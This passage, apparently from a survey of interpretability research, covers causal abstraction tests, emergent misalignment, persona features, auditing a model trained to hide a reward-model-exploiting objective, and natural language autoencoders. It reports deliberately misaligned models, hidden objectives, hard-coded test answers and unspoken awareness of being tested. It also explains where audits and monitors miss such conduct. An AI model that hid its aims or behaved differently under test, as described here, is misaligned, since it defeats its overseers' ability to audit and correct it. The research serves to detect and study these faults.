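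The rotation contained 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so it might have fitted quirks of the training questions. To check, the researchers trained a rotation on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it unchanged on $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. Rotations for the two-check diagram also worked, with an IIA of 83%, both when irrelevant text came before the question and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

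Researchers still use DAS. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, reports that a Llama model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclical concepts such as months. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses Boundless DAS and treats a high IIA as evidence that the network faithfully implements the diagram.

### The objection from flexible mappings

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that we may learn very little about a network from a high IIA. The definition of causal abstraction allows more complicated mappings from activations to a diagram than a rotation. They prove that if there is no limit on the mapping, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task.

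The proof mainly assumes that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible answer, some activation at that layer would produce it. It also requires the network to have enough neurons, in the right order, to match the steps in the diagram. A complicated enough mapping could then identify the original question from the activation and compute the lower check, even if the network never computed it. After a swap, the mapping could supply whatever activation makes the network give the predicted answer.

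The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. In one task, the model had to decide whether the items match in both of two pairs or differ in both. The answer is "yes" for AA BB and AB CD, and "no" for AA BC. The obvious algorithm compares the items within each pair and then compares the results. With a flexible mapping, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% for this algorithm, compared with about 50% for guessing.

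For a language task, Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate value was the order of the names. Flexible mappings gave an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size tested, and also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to have learned the task.

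In practice, flexible mappings did not fit every algorithm. On the task with two pairs, another candidate algorithm, which copies the first item before computing the answer, stayed near 50% IIA with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their flexible mapping was too small to do better. Their results on untrained networks still show that a high IIA from such a mapping is not evidence of a learned rule.

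### Limits on the mapping

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. In Sutter and colleagues' largest language model, the IIA from linear mappings rose roughly as the model got better at the task, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. This favors linear mappings, although the researchers say they cannot formally justify preferring them. Linear mappings also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task. The same could be true of the mapping that reached 90% IIA on Alpaca, since Alpaca answered only 85% of the questions correctly. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that a swap can sometimes put the model in a better state to answer.

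Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings one allows. Their example is a circuit for the task with two pairs. It computes whether the first pair matches, but finds the final answer directly from all four items, without separately computing whether the second pair matches. A mapping can still recover that value by combining the first pair's result with the final answer. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match. If such mappings are allowed, the circuit counts as implementing an algorithm that checks each pair separately, even though it never checks the second pair separately.

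Geiger and colleagues note in favour of linear mappings that later layers can easily read information that an earlier layer encodes linearly. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored such an intermediate value non-linearly. But small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can do so. Some that learned to repeat a list of symbols stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. An auditor who allows only linear mappings could miss a rule encoded this way.

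*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and does not learn a mapping. It keeps some of the network's activations, replaces the mechanisms that used the rest, and tests the smaller model with interchange interventions. This prevents researchers from fitting a mapping to the desired answer, but also from looking for a rule spread across many neurons.

### Tests on new inputs

Another reply is that a mapping should work on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible mappings on sentences with names that the mappings had not been trained on, the IIA was low. The mappings had apparently learned facts about particular names. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues had earlier run Boundless DAS on an untrained network, the IIA was as high as 69% on the original questions but fell to zero in the transfer tests that Alpaca had passed.

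These results make the Alpaca finding more convincing, because a mapping that had only memorised its training questions should not transfer to a new price range. But they do not establish which algorithm the model uses. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different algorithms can fit the same network.

### Parasite features

Simple mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where one direction in a network distinguishes inputs by some property and an unrelated direction changes the output. A mapping can link the two, creating a "parasite feature" that makes it appear that swapping the property controls the answer.

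The fruit classifier has two such directions, (3, −1) for roundness and (1, 3) for the output, and the direction (5, 1) mixes them. Copying the yellow apple's position along (5, 1) into the ordinary lemon changes the lemon's activation to about (3.69, 2.54), with a total of 11.3, which is just enough for "apple". The classifier labels both original photographs "lemon", but after the copy it outputs "apple", as a shape rule predicts. The shape rule correctly predicts the output for 10 of the 12 ways to copy this value from one of the four photographs to another, so its IIA is 83% even though the classifier ignores shape.

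Sutter and colleagues produced the same effect in language models. They invented a grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, so "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a rotation combined with a linear adjustment of just two coordinates made the subject's gender control the verb in the model Pythia-1b. This worked on sentences the researchers had kept out of training, so success on new examples of the same kind does not rule out a parasite feature. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the researchers proved that these too can create parasite features under stricter conditions.

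A parasite feature for a nonsensical rule is unlikely to deceive anyone. A more worrying example came from addition, where people had seriously proposed the rule. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, writes 1 and carries 1, which gives 91. If a model does the same, replacing its "carry" value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Sutter and colleagues used their mapping to make Llama 3.1 8B change its answers in this way. But deleting the two directions the mapping had found lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.

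The model therefore hardly relied on the directions that seemed to encode its "carry" value. This is strong but not conclusive evidence of a parasite feature, because a language model can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

Sutter and colleagues also plotted where ordinary inputs lie relative to the regions that produce each answer. For the real English rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verbs. For the two parasite features, the inputs lay in a neutral region where small shifts did not change the output, and the mapping changed the answer only by pushing the inputs out of that region. The Alpaca experiment predates this check, so its evidence for the two price comparisons rests mainly on the transfer tests.

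## Finding the features behind a trained-in fault

The tests of rules start from something researchers have written down, but researchers can also start from a known fault in a model and look for the concept responsible. Two projects from 2025 did this with language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The first studied models that had become malicious in general after training on a narrow bad task, and the second studied a model with a hidden objective.

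### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and the models also began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The group first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that its rate depended heavily on the questions, at 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the group had preregistered. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

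OpenAI researchers extended this work in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

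The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in another model after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to copy. Because a reward contains much less information than an example answer, Wang and colleagues suspect that bad training draws on something already present in the model.

### Comparing activations before and after training

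People might describe the training task as "giving bad car advice" and the result as "being generally evil", but neither description explains the other. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the text from which the model had originally learned language. They then gave the model 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and calculated for each feature i

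Δ_i = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. To find out which ones affected behaviour, they steered the original GPT-4o with each feature's direction. Steering too strongly makes a model incoherent, so they adjusted the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. They then selected the ten features that produced the most misalignment. Subtracting these features' directions from the misaligned models' activations reduced misalignment.

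To label the ten features, Wang and colleagues examined the texts that activated them most. The table shows six of them.

| Rank by increase | Label | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | toxic persona | toxic speech by morally questionable characters |
| 31 | sarcasm and satire | sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| 55 | sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| 89 | sarcastic advice | satire that encourages reckless schemes |
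| 249 | understatement | fiction that plays down what happens |
| 573 | first-person narrative | reflective prose and dialogue |

The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. It was also highly active on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, especially those that give the model a character to play. Nine features had larger increases in activation, but none was among the final ten. Comparing activations therefore produced candidates, and steering tests were needed to find which ones affected the model's behavior.

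Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. Imitating a malicious or sarcastic character makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens that character, which also affects the model's behaviour on other subjects. Some evidence from outside the SAE supports this, as reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

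OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looks at the features that became less active. The feature whose activation fell most usually activates most strongly at the marker that opens each assistant reply. Steering to restore it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with hardly any incoherent answers. However, subtracting features of this kind from the original model often did little to make it misaligned. They seem to protect against misalignment, while the toxic persona feature produces it.

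### Detecting and reversing the fault

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others, and a single test question could be enough to tell them apart. However, Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature partly because it increased in nine of the same models, so a test on models from other training procedures would be more convincing.

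The feature may also give an early warning. In the health experiments, misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the training examples were bad, and in the code experiments when 75% were. But the feature became substantially more active when only 5% were bad, though the models gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests. The increase at 5% could indicate misalignment that the test questions didn't detect, or it could reflect the bad examples in the training data.

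Retraining quickly reversed most of the damage. When Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and retrained it on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned after 35 steps of four examples each. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps. However, after retraining, the model given health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. Retraining on an unrelated subject may therefore remove the broad misalignment but leave more of the tendency to write insecure code.

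An auditor would usually have a harder task than Wang and colleagues, who already knew about the fault, had questions that reliably revealed it, and could compare versions of a model separated by only a short training run. When they ranked the features by their activations on the fine-tuning data, without using the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But an auditor would have to recognise that these four mattered, and the steering tests had relied on knowing which behaviour to measure.

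### Starting from a named trait

Wang and colleagues found features first and labelled them afterwards. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues instead started from a named trait and derived a direction for it. Their original traits included "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating", according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026).

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses their procedure. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. The model under study answers the same questions with both, and another model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. In *Persona Matters* (2026), which also follows Chen and colleagues, there are 20 questions per trait, and the researchers discard answers that score below 50 out of 100 for either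 coherence or the intended behaviour. The persona vector is then

v = average activation over answers with the trait − average activation over answers with its opposite

The same kind of subtraction gave the roundness direction in the fruit classifier. The method needs no sparse autoencoder, and researchers decide in advance what the direction should mean. Like a probe, though, it finds only the concepts they thought to name. An auditor with a vector for "evil" but none for "sarcastic" could miss much of what changed in GPT-4o. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* uses 53 traits to audit models, including traits specific to medicine and primary education.

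A persona vector also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of answers, such as their style. Nadaf reduced this problem by giving a model the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The difference in activations then depends on who the model has been told is speaking. Nadaf extracted a set of four directions for each of four subjects from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, before any bad training. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical and random sets would score about 0.0008.

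Removing the subjects' shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This supports the idea that bad training strengthens something the model already has. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have prevented the broad fault only because it stopped the training from working.

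*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers different evidence that the model's earlier state matters. The model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### What the label "persona" explains

A label is useful if it helps researchers predict which features affect behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* while repeating the SAE comparison on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes caused by the subject. As in GPT-4o, features related to jailbreaks and sarcasm became more active, and those related to the assistant's identity became less active.

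For three of the models, the researchers compared features they had chosen by label with 50 picked at random from the 200 that had increased most. At each feature's best steering strength, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for the random ones. The labels were therefore informative, although only a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment. The size of a feature's increase did not predict its effect. The strongest feature, labelled "harmful jailbreak persona", made the fourth model, Gemma 3 27B, give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

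Each misaligned model had its own pattern of bad behaviour, and none matched the pattern from any single feature, so the word "persona" may wrongly suggest a single character with one set of habits. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features produced megalomaniac declarations, strict moral rules about gender, and calls for collective action.

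The label also suggests that stories about evil characters should cause the fault. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind misalignment, many of which were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing must therefore have mattered as well as the theme.

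Researchers also disagree about how fine-tuning changes a model's characters. *Persona corruption and role miscasting*, a blog post, distinguishes between making every character behave worse and making the model adopt a bad character in more situations. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a third possibility, that training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. It proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving its questionnaire answers when it plays assigned characters. If the assistant still became harmful, that would mean a shift towards a bad character could occur without that damage. Wang and colleagues measured the increase in the toxic persona feature on questions to the assistant, not across many characters, so it does not show which of these changes occurred.

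### Challenges to the original findings

Some of the evidence may depend on superficial properties of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then stayed aligned when trained on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and further bad advice could misalign the model again.

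Rao and colleagues also found that sudden turns in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour. They did not test persona features or repeat the GPT-4o experiments, so their results do not refute Wang and colleagues' account, but the results are a reason to repeat the retraining experiment with answers of similar length.

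Much of the case for a change of character rests on Betley and colleagues' finding that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Nadaf's results raise a different doubt, about whether that finding holds for every model. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the version framed as educational, which is the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found.

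### The model with a hidden objective

A reward model is a second model that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model wrongly scores some answers too highly, such as recipes with chocolate, the language model may learn to exploit these errors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit such errors and to hide that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and repeats it in modified form with Llama 3.3 70B.

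In the replication, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases, or mistaken preferences, of reward models. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited many of the biases over answers that exploited few, and finally trained it not to reveal its objective when questioned. They left five biases out of the second stage, but that stage made the model exploit those more often too. This suggests that the model had learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model, although it had read about all the biases, including those five, in the documents.

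Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The SAE's contribution is hard to separate from that of the training data, because Marks and colleagues had trained their SAE on the same invented documents. The SAE could have had features for the biases partly because those documents described them.

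Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents repeated the audit in 2025. Single agents found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning were key to success. Anthropic had developed the agents on this task, so these rates may not apply to other models.

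An auditor can use the training documents to see what a model might have learned, but not whether the model uses that information. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues looked for signs that it does, using a standard SAE that had not been trained on the documents. Among the 20 features most active on the assistant token, which marks whose turn it is to speak, they found one that was also active wherever the model exploited a bias. It responded to needless decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote, as well as to the documents describing the biases. The feature thus connected seemingly unrelated habits to each other and to a likely source.

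An auditor might not have understood the feature, however. In the original Llama model, it was active mainly on technical text such as chemistry, so its ordinary label would not have suggested reward models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues already knew the objective when they found the feature, and they were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team. The feature was active in the right places, but this does not establish that it caused the behaviour. In a later audit, researchers examined a model with a hidden objective by using text explanations of its activations instead of feature labels.

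Researchers call the objective "reward-model sycophancy". A model with this objective might add both chocolate and unnecessary decimal places because it expects the reward model to like them. But sycophancy usually means flattering people or agreeing with them. An auditor who took the word in that sense might test whether the model accepts users' mistakes and never ask it for a recipe. AI agents made a similar error in the AuditBench study. They read accurate descriptions of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, but interpreted this as sycophancy and missed the behaviour they were supposed to find.

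### Whether features help auditors

AuditBench contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the models. The best additional tool, which had the models continue a wide range of texts written by another model, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit overall.

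SAE features did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent detected a model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. With SAE features related to regulation and criticism of governments, it succeeded in eight. But two tools that automatically tried many prompts each succeeded in 15. In another case, the model hard-coded the answers to test cases, and the SAE revealed features for the input format of programming contests. The agents did not form the right hypothesis from these features, and their general coding questions did not uncover the hard-coding.

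These results may depend on how researchers implanted the behaviours, so *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that had arisen without deliberate training. Agents predicted whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Those with access to SAE features did no better than those who only read the conversation. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the result may not apply to more complicated misconduct. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive, and checking them by changing the prompt or the activations where possible.

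Comparing two models may not require an SAE either. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that having a language model describe the differences between models worked about as well as a method based on SAE features. Wang and colleagues reported that SAEs had led them to useful hypotheses faster than simpler methods of analysing activations. However, they then tested each hypothesis directly by steering, and a description of the models' answers cannot provide such a test.

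## Translating a language model's activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An auditor can read these passages and look for ideas that should play no part in the task, without needing a list of concepts. Sparse autoencoder features require an extra step, because the auditor has to work out what each feature means before using it to form a hypothesis.

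### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go in its prompt, and writes an explanation of it. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

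where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the verbaliser's explanation and AR(z) is the reconstructor's copy. This is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of feature strengths. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for explanations that lead to accurate copies.

To measure success, researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

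FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose a verbaliser could use only one word for each of the four fruit photographs, whose activations were (6, 3), (4, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 4). If it named the shape, the best reconstructions would be (5, 2) for "round" and (2, 3) for "oval". The average squared error on the unscaled activations would be 2, compared with 4.5 from using the overall mean for every photograph, so the FVE would be 0.56. If it named the apparent colour, the error would be 2.5 and the FVE 0.44. Training would therefore favour naming the shape, even though the classifier's output depends on redness. A good reconstruction shows that the explanation carries information encoded in the activation, but the model may not use that information.

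The loss also doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages of text and described what a language model would be "thinking" about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. During that stage, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from straying too far from its earlier writing style.

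The researchers tested whether the explanations contained a private code by shuffling their parts, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, because of the warm start, the explanations may reflect Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about how language models think.

### A planned rhyme

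Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanations mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, as earlier research had found in Claude Haiku 3.5.

To test the idea, the researchers edited an explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original's activation from the edited version's to get a direction. They steered the model with this direction at the line break, much as Sakata and colleagues had moved Paris to Germany. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and the edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some of the new lines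 were odd, including one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the direction might just have made words about mice more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and steered the model in the resulting direction, it gave odd numbers much more often.

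Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) prefer a weaker interpretation, that the model may have responded to the added direction as it would to a new instruction in its prompt. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the choice, but not whether the activation holds a belief, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

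### A reply in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. That word does not seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations they examined, each with a different reply language, the explanations referred to that language well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

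The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from weak clues when it should have relied on the language of the message. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. A model could learn from such examples to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

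This is one of the clearest successes for the method, because the explanations led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check without the NLA. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect an output, supported this. References to deception also appeared in the explanations, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A person still has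 to decide which parts of an explanation to believe.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test how a model behaves before they release it, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 did not write down. In each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated an explanation for each. The transcript counted as "aware" if a second model judged that any of the explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives several of the results in the table.

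| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The 4% came from two of 50 sessions, both about designing evaluations. The share exceeded 5% on ten of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

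These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one explanation mentioning testing is enough to count a transcript as aware. If each transcript's 50 explanations were independent and one in every 170 explanations mentioned testing, about 26% of transcripts would count as aware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect this belief. They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly. They also rewrote test questions to look more realistic, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. In all 11 tests, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several differences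 were small enough to be due to chance.

Šekrst and Geld object that an activation encoding something else, such as artificial wording or a benchmark's format, would respond to these changes in the same way. The judging rules strengthen this objection because they counted as a sign of awareness an explanation that mentioned a "GPQA-style question", GPQA being a well-known set of science questions. A model could detect that resemblance without inferring that it was being tested, just as a student might recognise an exam-style question in a textbook.

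The method can also miss suspicions. In a safety test that gave the model a chance to harm someone in a simulated workplace, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them. The 50 tokens were a small part of responses several thousand tokens long, and even tokens next to the written suspicion had explanations that did not mention it. Finding no sign of awareness in a transcript's explanations is therefore weak evidence that the model was unaware.

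Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but the model might work this out only when asked, or answer dishonestly. The verbaliser receives one activation at a time, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect it to have less opportunity to draw new conclusions. They acknowledge that a linear probe might also detect awareness of being tested.

### Auditing the model with a hidden objective

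The researchers also tried NLAs on the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit a reward model's errors and hide this aim. In earlier audits of that model, SAEs had helped only when their training data included the invented documents about these errors. This time, they trained an NLA and an SAE on general text alone and gave both to AI agents, which also questioned the model. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

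Agents with the NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data, according to Anthropic. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed unnecessary chocolate in the reply and read explanations of the reply's activations. Some explanations described the chocolate as an example of a known reward-model bias. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

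The NLA had two advantages. First, it started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. An auditor of a real model could also start from a copy. Second, the researchers chose a layer where earlier work on this model had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained NLAs on a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor who did not already know about the objective would have lacked this guidance and might have chosen the wrong layer.

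The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the model's habits. It also added nothing when agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, because they soon found those documents by simply searching for "reward model". The method seems most useful when nobody knows what to search for, or when no single document explains the behaviour.

### False details

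NLA explanations often contain false statements. One explanation of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. These mistakes usually fit the general subject of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about themes were true more often than specific details, and that statements repeated across several nearby tokens were more reliable than isolated ones.

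They also deleted statements one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true statements worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false statements related to the subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated false ones. The effects varied too much to show whether a particular statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

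Šekrst and Geld take these results to show that text scores well if it leads the reconstructor to the right region of activation space, whether or not the text is true. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first is that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the second does not improve the reconstruction. Someone could then replace the second part with a false account of the model's purpose and get almost the same score, provided the new wording did not shift the reconstruction much.

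Readers can check statements about the input against the original text, but they have no such record of the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their tests for false statements cover only claims about the input. They advise auditors to look for recurring themes and then check any hypothesis by another method, as they did with the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works least well for released models with hidden aims, which are the models that most need auditing. Auditors have no known objective to check such a model against, as they would for a model that researchers trained for an experiment.

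### Whether the text only rewrites the input

A verbaliser could also score well by reproducing the input, a problem known as text inversion. The reconstructor could then compute much the same activation from the copied text as the original model did. The explanation would be accurate, but an auditor who already had the input would learn nothing from it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that complete copying is impossible in their set-up, because explanations are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and many activations come from longer texts, but they do see partial copying. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured how far copying could go by building an NLA that read activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. They then trained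 a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, not far below the full system's roughly 0.8, which shows that a high FVE is possible without any interpretation of the activation.

Some explanations contain information that the input does not. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of each of four base models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without stating it. They then gave the copies the same prompts, none of which contained these words. The explanations included the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

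The NLAs in this experiment were trained on the base models, before the copies learned a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) likewise found that researchers can reuse an NLA on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models tested. An auditor may therefore not need to train a new NLA for every version.

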